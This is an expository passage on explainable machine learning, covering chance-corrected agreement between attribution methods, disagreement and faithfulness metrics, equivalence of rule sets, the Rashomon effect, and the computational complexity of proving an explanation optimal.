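Many studies still report agreement without a chance level. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 words or word pieces from five methods and found an average Jaccard index of 0.27. The index was 0.33 for an abstract about a tumour and 0.17 for one in a vague "general" category, where the model classified only 6% of abstracts correctly. They conclude that methods agree more where the model performs better. But they used only one abstract per category, and the chance level depends on the abstract's length. Two random lists of 20 words would have a Jaccard index of about 0.11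 if drawn from a 100-word text and about 0.03 if drawn from a 300-word text.

### Chance levels in a study of DNA models

A chance level is most misleading when it differs between the things being compared. Han and Kim (2026) examined models that predict where proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA, in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each factor tends to attach at a short characteristic sequence, called its motif. Researchers test an explanation by taking the stretch of DNA with the highest importance scores and measuring how much of the known motif it overlaps. This test compares an explanation with a known motif instead of a second method, but the same arithmetic applies.

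If a motif has length L and the model's input is a window of N letters, a randomly placed stretch of the same length overlaps the motif by about L / (N − L + 1) on average. With windows of 512 letters and motifs of 6 to 21 letters, this chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427 across 268 factors, a 3.6-fold difference due only to motif length.

An earlier study had sorted five factors into three classes, reporting good motif recovery for CTCF and MAX, degraded recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim trained their own models on the same factors. They used higher chance levels because motifs tend to lie near the middle of the window, where a method could find them by position alone.

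| Factor | Earlier verdict | Raw overlap | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | good | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | degraded | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | good | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | almost none | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | almost none | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim conclude that only two classes remain, with three factors recovered above chance and two not recovered at all. The correction accounts for only part of this result, since GATA1 already has a higher raw overlap than MAX in their models. A fairer test uses the earlier study's results, which Han and Kim read off a published chart. Dividing these by the simple chance level gives 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1, so GATA1 no longer looks like a failure. Multiplying back gives raw overlaps of about 0.59 for CTCF and 0.31 for MAX, a nearly twofold gap that the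 correction removes.

The explanation may not be the cause of the low scores for TBP and SP1. The TBP model gave random DNA a higher average score (0.983) than real binding sites (0.745), so it had probably not learned to recognize the motif.

### Methods that answer different questions

Even a disagreement well below the chance level does not show that either method has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to five choices that importance methods make, often without stating them:

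- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference, or baseline, is what the input is compared with.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby.
- The conservation rule specifies what quantity a method passes back through a network's layers.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. If a loan model's score rises steadily with salary, a salary of $40,000 contributes positively when the baseline is zero and negatively when the baseline is an average salary of $50,000. Both results are correct because they measure the effect of salary relative to different baselines.

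The value function matters when features are correlated. Suppose the data contain both annual and monthly salary, and the model reads only the annual figure. One version of SHAP replaces an absent feature with values drawn from the data, regardless of the other features, and gives all the credit to annual salary. Another version estimates the absent feature from the ones that are present. Monthly salary determines annual salary exactly, so each gets half the credit. The first version describes what the model uses, while the second describes what information predicts its output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time when features are correlated.

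The two groups of methods in the COMPAS results also measure different things. In a linear model, Gradient returns a feature's weight, while Gradient×Input returns the weight multiplied by the feature's value. A feature with a large weight and a value near zero therefore ranks high under Gradient and low under Gradient×Input.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, found another cause of disagreement in the model itself, which is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. They studied SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP), which show the average output as one feature varies, and permutation feature importance (PFI), which replaces a feature with noise and measures the effect. They split a model into a constant, a term for each feature and a term for each interaction. PDP ignores the interaction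 terms, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, and PFI gives each feature the whole of every interaction it takes part in.

In a model that multiplies two independent features, each averaging zero, the output is 1 when both features equal 1, and all of it comes from the interaction. PDP gives each feature 0, SHAP gives each 1/2 and PFI gives each 1.

Laberge and colleagues prove that the three methods, given the same background data, agree exactly on any model without interactions. A disagreement under that condition therefore shows that the model has interactions, and it can also help in finding a better explanation. In one of their examples, a model returns feature x₀ if x₁ is at least zero, and x₂ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, the methods disagree strongly about x₁. Splitting the data near x₁ = 0 leaves a simple linear model on each side, and the methods then agree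 closely.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

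Suppose a user wants to know from such a score whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the current input. A test has high specificity if it rarely rejects "rises" when that is true, and high sensitivity if it usually rejects "rises" when the truth is "falls". Both are measured on the model where the test does worst. The theorem states that, for any pair of local behaviours and any test based only on the scores,

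specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no test can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the models under consideration can behave in any of the relevant ways near the input and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition.

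The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline, so such changes can give a feature any score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. For example, a loan score might rise with salary up to $50,000 and fall slightly above that. For an applicant who earns $60,000, salary could get a large positive score compared with a baseline of zero, although a raise would lower the loan score.

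The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. It does not cover Gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. It also concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still be informative about many models. But Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. They trained ten networks on each dataset and found SHAP and Integrated Gradients close to random guessing, both at predicting the better direction to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

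Two methods can agree perfectly and both mislead. If a model has only one feature, completeness allows only one possible score, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients must return the same number. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, and found that the sign of this shared score gave the wrong local direction in 25% to 50% of cases.

Disagreement between two methods can prove more than agreement can. If both are meant to find the same 20 correct features, but their lists of 20 share only eight, then at least one list has no more than 14 correct features. This is because the correct features on the two lists can total at most 28, which is the 20 correct features plus the eight shared ones counted a second time. If the lists were identical, both could still be entirely wrong.

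### Why faithfulness metrics cannot settle the matter

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that faithfulness metrics do not agree with one another on tabular classification tasks. So when two methods disagree, which one scores higher on faithfulness may depend on the metric.

Two popular metrics test a rationale, which is a set of words said to explain a prediction. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when only those words are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a model gives any review a 90% chance of being positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "well" and "made", and a 10% chance otherwise. One particular review contains all four words.

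| Rationale | Confidence with only these words | Confidence without them | Fall for sufficiency | Fall for comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| "not", "well" | 10% | 10% | 80 points | 80 points |

The first rationale has a perfect sufficiency score, better than the second's, but the second scores better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity measures how well a set of importance scores predicts the change in output when the input changes.

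A single metric can also rank methods differently depending on its settings. The deletion metric replaces an image's pixels, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the model's output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied it to over 15 methods on more than 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the replacement, such as black pixels, blur or noise. They prove that for linear models, replacing features with zero makes Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and two other methods optimal, while adding random noise makes Gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. These are the same two groups that disagreed on COMPAS, so the choice of replacement determines in advance which group the metric favors.

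The insertion metric, which starts from a blank or altered image and restores the most important pixels first, gave more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images unlike the model's normal inputs, so they do not trust it either. The DNA models had a similar problem. When Han and Kim masked every letter of the input, the CTCF model still gave a score of 0.596, above the threshold for "yes". Masking the most important quarter of the letters raised the score from 0.676 to 0.767.

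Metrics for written explanations also disagree often. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness tests to explanations that language models gave for their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests disagreed on 48.3% of the explanations. Two tests that returned yes or no at random with equal probability would disagree on 50%, but this comparison is rough because the chance level depends on how often each test returns yes.

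*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that most of these metrics rank features by the size of the score and ignore its sign. They therefore cannot resolve disputes about sign, such as the one in the loan example, where two explanations gave bankruptcy opposite signs.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Someone has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, which state the main reasons for the decision. The law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but leave others open.

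A user with a precise question may not need to choose a metric. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know, then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher salary would have changed a loan decision, a lender can raise the salary in the application and run the model again.

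## When do two different sets of rules say the same thing?

A rule set is a group of if-then rules, and different rules may lead to different outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse". Researchers can compare the text of two rule sets by counting the rules or conditions they share, or compare their effect by checking whether they give the same output for the same inputs. These two comparisons can give opposite results.

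McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, give a simple example of different text with the same effect. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, and each path through it amounts to a rule. Their two trees both output yes only if two conditions hold, but they check the conditions in a different order. Suppose the conditions are that a loan applicant has a job and has never been bankrupt. The trees then have these rules for refusal:

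| Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|
| no job → refuse | past bankruptcy → refuse |
| job AND past bankruptcy → refuse | no past bankruptcy AND no job → refuse |

The trees have no refusal rule in common, but they lead to exactly the same refusals when no information is missing. If the lender doesn't know whether a bankrupt applicant has a job, the lender can't get past the first question in Tree 1, but Tree 2 still leads to a refusal.

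Two rules can also look similar but apply to different cases. "Job AND salary over $50,000 AND no past bankruptcy → approve" shares two of its three conditions with "job AND salary over $50,000 AND past bankruptcy → approve", but no applicant could meet both rules. *ARuleCon* (2026), a paper on converting detection rules between security-monitoring systems, warns that similarity scores can be misleadingly high when rules look alike but have different meanings.

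### One pair scored at every level

In the example with twelve inputs, "A OR B" covers inputs 1 to 5 and "B OR C" covers inputs 1 to 7. The two explanations can be scored in at least five ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | How much of one explanation's text is also in the other? |
| Rule-level Jaccard | 1/3 | 0.33 | Of the rules that either explanation uses, what share do both use? |
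| Input-level Jaccard | 5/7 | 0.71 | Of the inputs that either explanation covers, what share do both cover? |
| Same output | 10/12 | 0.83 | How often would a user get the same answer from both? |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.83 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) | 0.68 | How far does their agreement exceed chance? |

The first two scores matter to someone who has to read or maintain the rules, and the other three to someone who only uses the answers. With two rules chosen from a pool of four, a score of 0.50 for shared rules is what chance would give, so the overlap in rules is no evidence that the two methods agree. The methods' outputs, however, match well beyond chance.

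Unlike the Jaccard index, "same output" and kappa also depend on the inputs that neither explanation covers. Adding a thousand more of these inputs would raise "same output" to 0.998 and kappa to 0.83.

### Matching conditions to a known rule

*Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2021) is an early attempt to score rules by their text. Decision mining recovers the rules behind business decisions from records of past cases. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma generated records for 2,000 manufactured parts from a known rule, then counted by hand how many of the rule's six conditions each method found. The rule required each of three measurements to lie between a lower and an upper limit stored with the part.

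Precision and recall here count conditions instead of inputs. Recall is the share of true conditions that the method found, and precision is the share of the conditions it found that are true. (The paper's printed formula for precision repeats the one for recall, but its results fit this definition.) Four of their nine results show how far the text and the outputs can diverge:

| Data | Rule found | Accuracy | F1 for conditions |
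|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | measurements compared with fixed numbers | 100% | undefined (no matches) |
| Parts | measurements compared with stored limits | 100% | 1 |
| Travel expenses | overspent amount above 10.11 | 100% | undefined (no matches) |
| Travel expenses | requested budget below total declared | 83% | 1 |

The first rule sorted every test part correctly, though it matched none of the six conditions. For example, it required one measurement to be above 9.5, but the stored limit was 10. It would therefore wrongly accept a part measuring 9.6, and it could fail on any part with different limits.

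The last row is less convincing because Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma did not know the true rule for the travel expenses. They assumed that a trip counted as overspent if the requested budget was below the total declared, and the perfect F1 shows only that one method found that rule. The 83% accuracy is evidence against their assumption, since the true rule should reproduce nearly all the recorded results unless the records contain many errors.

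Matching by hand requires some judgement about wording. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma accepted "NOT (measurement < lower limit)" as a match for "measurement ≥ lower limit", which a simple text comparison would miss. *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (Sirocchi and Verda, 2025) describes several ways to automate the comparison. Some methods compare every rule in one set with every rule in the other, or pair each rule with its closest counterpart. These methods are slow for large sets and often assume that only one rule applies to each input. A more recent method turns the rules into lists of word counts and compares those.

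Sirocchi and Verda's own measure calculates how much each feature, and each pair of features, contributes to each rule set. It scales each rule set's figures to a total of 100, then calculates the distance between the two sets of figures. The distance shows whether the rule sets rely on the same features, but not whether they use them in the same way. Two rule sets that both depended only on salary would have a distance of zero, even if one approved applicants above $30,000 and the other above $80,000.

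### Redundant and contradictory rules

Counting shared rules can also be misleading when some rules have no effect. If the twelve-input example allowed three rules, "A OR B OR C" would cover inputs 1 to 7, the same inputs as "B OR C". Rule A is redundant here because B already covers inputs 2 and 3, and C already covers 4 and 5. Adding A to "B OR C" therefore changes no outputs, but it doubles the rule-level Jaccard index with "A OR B" from 1/3 to 2/3.

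Siala and colleagues define two rule sets as equivalent if they have the same default output and, for every output, their rules cover the same inputs. A rule is redundant if removing it leaves an equivalent set. They test for redundancy with a solver, a program that searches for an input meeting a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for a possible input that meets the rule's conditions but not those of any other rule with the same output. If no such input exists, the rule is redundant.

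Single conditions can be redundant too. If no unemployed applicant can have a salary over $50,000, then "employed" adds nothing to "employed AND salary over $50,000". Another rule can also make a condition unnecessary. Suppose a lender accepts applications only from people who are employed or retired, and uses these rules:

- no past bankruptcy AND employed → approve
- no past bankruptcy AND retired → approve

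Suppose every applicant is either employed or retired, and a rule set contains "employed and no past bankruptcy → approve" and "retired and no past bankruptcy → approve". Removing "employed" from the first rule extends it only to retired applicants, whom the second rule already covers. The two rules together are therefore equivalent to the single rule "no past bankruptcy → approve". If students could also apply, the single rule would approve those with no past bankruptcy, but the original two rules would not cover them. Whether two rule sets are equivalent therefore depends on which inputs are possible.

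Siala and colleagues found that redundant conditions are common. They learned 196 classification trees with the software library scikit-learn, and 175 contained conditions that other paths made unnecessary. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant. The check ran out of time on the other 21. Entire redundant rules were less common, occurring in 42 of 180 rule sets from the program Boomer and 16 of 127 from the program Orange. Removing redundant parts before counting does not fully solve the problem, because the result can depend on the order of removal.

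Rules can also contradict each other. Among pairs of rules with different outputs, 0.25% to 9.4% of those from Anchors did, depending on the dataset and model. The figure was about half for Orange and 99% for Boomer, which deliberately combines many overlapping rules.

A rule set with contradictions needs a tie-break, so its rules alone do not determine its output. Two such sets can be equivalent by Siala and colleagues' definition and still give different outputs if they break ties differently. Siala and colleagues prove that equivalent sets always give the same outputs if neither contains a contradiction.

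### The Rashomon effect

Two good methods can return different rules simply because many different models or explanations fit almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every candidate that scores within a chosen margin of the best one. McTavish and colleagues define it for decision trees as all trees f for which

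Obj(f) ≤ Obj(f*) + ε

Here f* is the best tree, ε is the margin, and Obj is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. In the twelve-input example, with IoU as the score and a margin of 0.03, the Rashomon set contains only "B OR C" (0.857) and "A OR B" (0.833).

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gave the first complete list of such a set for small decision trees on real data. McTavish and colleagues then used the same method to count how many of the listed trees actually behave differently:

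| Dataset | Trees in the Rashomon set (average) | Trees that behave differently (average) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

At least three-quarters of the trees on each dataset were duplicates in effect, but more than a thousand different trees remained on three of the four datasets. Listing them all takes a lot of memory and time, so *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster method that usually finds almost all of them.

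*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a method for explaining neural networks could cope with the Rashomon effect. The method starts from importance scores for individual predictions, produced by LIME, KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients, and finds groups of features that are often important together. For each group, it builds rules from ranges of values that contain inputs with the same output and few or no inputs with a different output. It then selects a small number of these rules that together cover the inputs with that output, and joins them with OR.

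The researchers trained 50 networks of similar accuracy on each of 14 datasets. For all but 13 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule for every output and had an overall precision better than chance. They call the method robust because its scores varied little between networks trained on the same data, with a standard deviation in F1 of at most 0.05 on most datasets.

This kind of robustness concerns how well each rule set fits its own network, so the rule sets may look very different. On the HELOC dataset, F1 averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the number of rules averaged 14 with a standard deviation of 10.6. This variation is not necessarily a fault, because if two equally accurate networks behave differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too.

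However, CFIRE can also produce different rules for the same network. For a network that predicts whether people donated blood in a certain period, it gave these two rule sets:

| Scores used | Rule for "did not donate" | Rule for "donated" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount 250–4,250 | Recency 1–4 AND Amount 1,250–8,500 | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | Recency 0–23 AND Time 2–98 | Amount 4,625–8,500 | 0.895 |

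(Another table in the paper gives the LIME rules an F1 of 0.835.) The two sets share no rules and are not equivalent. For a person with an Amount of 4,500, a Recency of 2 and a Time of 50, the LIME rules predict "donated" and the other rules predict "did not donate". One set must therefore be wrong about the network's output for that person, even though their scores are nearly equal.

The LIME rules also contradict each other. Anyone with an Amount between 1,250 and 4,250 and a Recency between 1 and 4 meets the conditions of both, so CFIRE uses the more accurate rule.

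### Proving a difference and proving sameness

The blood donor in this example is a witness, a single case that proves an existence claim when someone checks it. One input on which two rule sets give different outputs proves that they differ, even if they agree on every other input. Proving that they are the same requires ruling out a difference on every possible input.

If there are few possible inputs, a computer can try them all. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) did this for rules over three whole-number fields with a limited range, including every way of swapping the fields. It found no equivalent rules in different pools, but cautions that rules that are not equivalent may still agree often.

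Most models accept too many inputs to check them all, so researchers use a test set, which can easily miss a difference. "A OR B" and "B OR C" differ only on inputs 6 and 7. A random test on six of the twelve inputs has a 23% chance of including neither, in which case it would show perfect agreement. Larger tests give more assurance. If two rule sets agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. That may be enough for many purposes, but it is weaker than equivalence and does not apply to inputs from elsewhere.

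Searching for differences directly has a similar limitation. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) train a decision tree to predict where two models' outputs will differ, and return the tree's paths as rules. For "A OR B" and "B OR C", a perfect result would be "C AND NOT A", which covers exactly inputs 6 and 7.

In one experiment, they retrained a model after a large change in the data and required each path to contain at least 1% of the training samples. An average of 7.5 rules covered 82% of the disagreements between the old and new models, with a precision of 86%. When the change was slight noise, an average of two rules covered 25% of the disagreements. When they raised the minimum to 10%, the method returned no rules, although the two models still differed.

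Proving that two decision trees always give the same output doesn't require trying every input. Each input follows exactly one path through a tree, so two trees differ only if some input follows a path in one and a path with a different output in the other. The number of pairs of paths to check is the number of paths in one tree multiplied by the number in the other. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that checking whether two trees are equivalent takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the trees' size.

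McTavish and colleagues had instead reduced each tree to a shortest equivalent formula, an OR of ANDs, and compared the formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that this can take exponential time. A tree can also have several shortest formulas, so the method could wrongly report a difference if it produced different formulas for two equivalent trees. The procedure avoids this if it always selects the same formula, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that most programming languages do not guarantee that.

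## Why is it harder to show that no better rule combination exists than to show that one does?

To show that a better rule combination exists, someone only has to produce one. If a method returns "A OR B" in the twelve-input example, "B OR C" shows that a better pair exists. Anyone can check from the twelve inputs that its IoU is 6/7, against 5/6 for "A OR B". It doesn't matter whether "B OR C" was found by a lucky guess or a long search.

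The claim that nothing beats "B OR C" concerns every other explanation. The most direct proof is a complete list of scores, which has only ten rows here:

| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.667 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.500 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.429 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.143 |
| A OR B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.833 |
| A OR C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |
| A OR D | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |
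| B OR C | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.857 |
| B OR D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.429 |
| C OR D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |

The list proves that "B OR C" is best only if it includes every explanation and every score is right. Someone who checks nine rows still can't rule out a mistake in the tenth. A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a claim without repeating the whole search. A witness is an excellent certificate, but checking the list takes as much work as compiling it, so the list is a poor one.

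The same difference appears in counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a model that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It suggests the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would suggest the mountains, and running the model once proves this. The stronger claim that the model never suggests the cinema for someone who likes skiing covers every temperature, and it is false because the model suggests the cinema on mild days. Amgoud and Cooper found that nearly all existing counterfactual methods return explanations of the weaker kind, which need only one changed input.

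### How quickly the list grows

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for the number of logical descriptions a search would have to consider for one unit. They make two assumptions that are standard in this research. No concept appears twice in a formula, and each new concept joins the end of the formula so far, as in "((water OR river) AND NOT blue)". With m concepts, c connectives and a maximum length of n concepts, the number of formulas is

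Σ c^(k−1) × m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1), summed over k = 1 to n

For a formula of length k, there are m choices for the first concept, m − 1 for the next, and so on, and c choices for each of the k − 1 connectives. The table below gives the numbers for 1,198 concepts and the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT. The last column assumes a computer that scores a million formulas per second.

| Length | Formulas of that length | Time to score them all |
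|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,198 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 4,302,018 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 15,435,640,584 | 4.3 hours |
| 4 | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ years |

There are about 15 billion (1.5 × 10¹⁰) formulas of length three or less. Confirming that a given formula is better requires scoring only that formula, but showing by brute force that no better one exists requires scoring them all. Scoring a million formulas per second is optimistic, because each score requires a comparison at every position in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin put the total for Mu and Andreas's settings at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, which they consider infeasible.

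The formula overcounts explanations because it counts "water OR river" and "river OR water" separately. For the twelve-input example, it gives 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 explanations instead of ten. Removing duplicates shortens the list, but the list still grows rapidly as the allowed explanation length increases.

Most researchers therefore use beam search, which extends only the few best partial formulas at each step and drops the rest. If a beam search finds nothing better, a better formula may still exist among those it never scored. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations from earlier beam searches were not the best available.

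### "Some" and "every"

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Many problems about explanations are probably not in P, and they differ in what is needed to prove that an answer is correct.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines a yes-or-no problem as being in NP if every "yes" answer can be verified efficiently, and in coNP if every "no" answer can. Problems that combine "some" and "every" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which has two classes, Σ₂ and Π₂.

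| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does some candidate pass a quick check? | Does any combination have an IoU above 0.85? |
| coNP | Does every candidate pass a quick check? | Does every combination have an IoU of 0.86 or less? |
| Σ₂ | Is there a candidate that works in every case? | Are there three features that fix the output, whatever the values of the others? |
| Π₂ | Is there a suitable case for every candidate? | Is there an input on which each rival explanation fails? |

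A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The other classes have their own versions of these terms.

### Choosing rules from a pool

*Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (Kolaitis, Popa and Qian, 2019) studies a problem very close to the one in the twelve-input example. Given a pool of rules and a set of correct answers, the task is to find the subset of rules with the fewest errors, counting false positives and false negatives together. One of the paper's examples is a medical database that must recognise when "Morgan J" on two papers is the same person. One candidate rule requires the same name and at least two shared co-authors, and another requires at least three.

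The paper proves that the question "Is there a subset with at most k errors?" is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to verify by counting the errors of one subset. To prove the problem is hard, the paper shows that any fast algorithm for it would also solve set cover, a well-known NP-complete problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every item. For example, a health service might ask whether k clinics would be enough to serve every town.

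The proof turns each clinic into a rule. The rule covers the towns the clinic serves, which count as correct, and one dummy input of its own, which counts as an error. If k clinics serve every town, their k rules make exactly k errors, one for each dummy input. Conversely, if a set of rules makes at most k errors but misses t towns, adding a rule to cover each missed town removes t false negatives and adds at most t dummy inputs, so the total does not rise. The resulting rules correspond to at most k clinics that together serve every town. So k clinics are enough to serve every town exactly when some set of rules makes at most k errors.

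Kolaitis and colleagues call a subset of rules Pareto-optimal if no other subset makes fewer errors without being larger, or is smaller without making more errors. Deciding whether a given subset is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete. So is deciding whether it has the fewest errors possible and the smallest size among subsets with that many errors. In both cases, one better subset is enough to prove that the answer is "no", but proving "yes" requires showing that no subset is better.

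Proving that the lowest possible number of errors is exactly k requires showing both that some subset makes k errors and that no subset makes fewer. Kolaitis and colleagues prove that deciding whether k is the minimum is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP part with a coNP part. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a subset whose number of errors is within any fixed multiple of the minimum.

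### Explanations that must hold for every input

Choosing rules is even harder when checking a single candidate means verifying a claim about every input. A sufficient reason is a set of an input's features that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. It is like one of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors with a required precision of 100%.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites 2020 results showing that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂-hard for neural networks. The difference comes from how hard it is to check a candidate. In a tree, an algorithm can follow every path compatible with the fixed features and see whether they all lead to the same output. A neural network has no such list of paths, so the check may have to consider every combination of values for the remaining features.

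A reason is irreducible if no feature can be dropped from it without making it insufficient. "Smallest" is a stronger claim. Suppose a loan model approves anyone who has a job and also has savings or a guarantor. An applicant with none of these has two irreducible reasons for refusal, "no job" and "no savings AND no guarantor". Neither condition can be dropped from the second reason, but "no job" is still smaller. Checking that a reason is irreducible only requires removing each feature in turn, whereas showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller set, including those that share no features with it.

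This distinction may explain a contradiction in the literature. The overview by Artelt and colleagues lists the smallest-reason problem for decision trees as solvable in polynomial time, but Bassan and colleagues report that it is NP-hard. They also report that irreducible reasons for trees can be found in polynomial time, so the overview's entry probably refers to those.

Removing one feature at a time no longer works if the required precision is below 100%. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's income and the loan amount are both medium, or if neither is. Income and loan amount can each be low, medium or high, with equal probability. For an application where both are medium, fixing both features gives a precision of 100%, fixing just one gives 1/3, and fixing neither gives 5/9. If the required precision is 50%, both features can be removed together, even though removing either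 one alone makes the precision too low. Bassan and colleagues report that with such thresholds, finding even an irreducible reason is NP-hard for decision trees.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that give each input the majority label of its k most similar training examples. When features are yes-or-no and k is a fixed odd number of at least three, checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most a given size exists is Σ₂-complete.

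*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) requires a good explanation to guarantee the model's output on every possible input it covers. It also requires that no other explanation of the same decision cover all of those inputs and more. In one of the paper's examples, a model outputs yes for every woman, and only women can be pregnant. "Pregnant" guarantees a yes, but "woman" does too and covers more people, so "pregnant" does not meet the second requirement.

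Here "woman" is the witness, and one such rival is enough to reject an explanation. To accept an explanation, someone must rule out every rival that covers an extra input, by finding either an input on which the rival gives the wrong output or one that the original explanation covers and the rival does not. Cooper and Amgoud prove that deciding whether to accept an explanation is Π₂-complete, even when the model is fully known.

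Someone who has the best explanation may also want the next best. Liberatore and Schaerf (2018) studied this problem in *On the Complexity of Second-Best Abductive Explanations* for logical descriptions of a situation, where an explanation is a set of hypotheses that would account for an observation. For instance, a flat battery would explain why a car won't start. They assume that one or more of the best explanations are known and ask whether a proposed explanation is the best of the rest. Deciding this is DP-complete if explanations have no ranking, or if the only requirement is that they contain no unnecessary hypotheses. It is Π₂-complete if explanations with fewer hypotheses rank higher, because the check must then rule out every smaller set.

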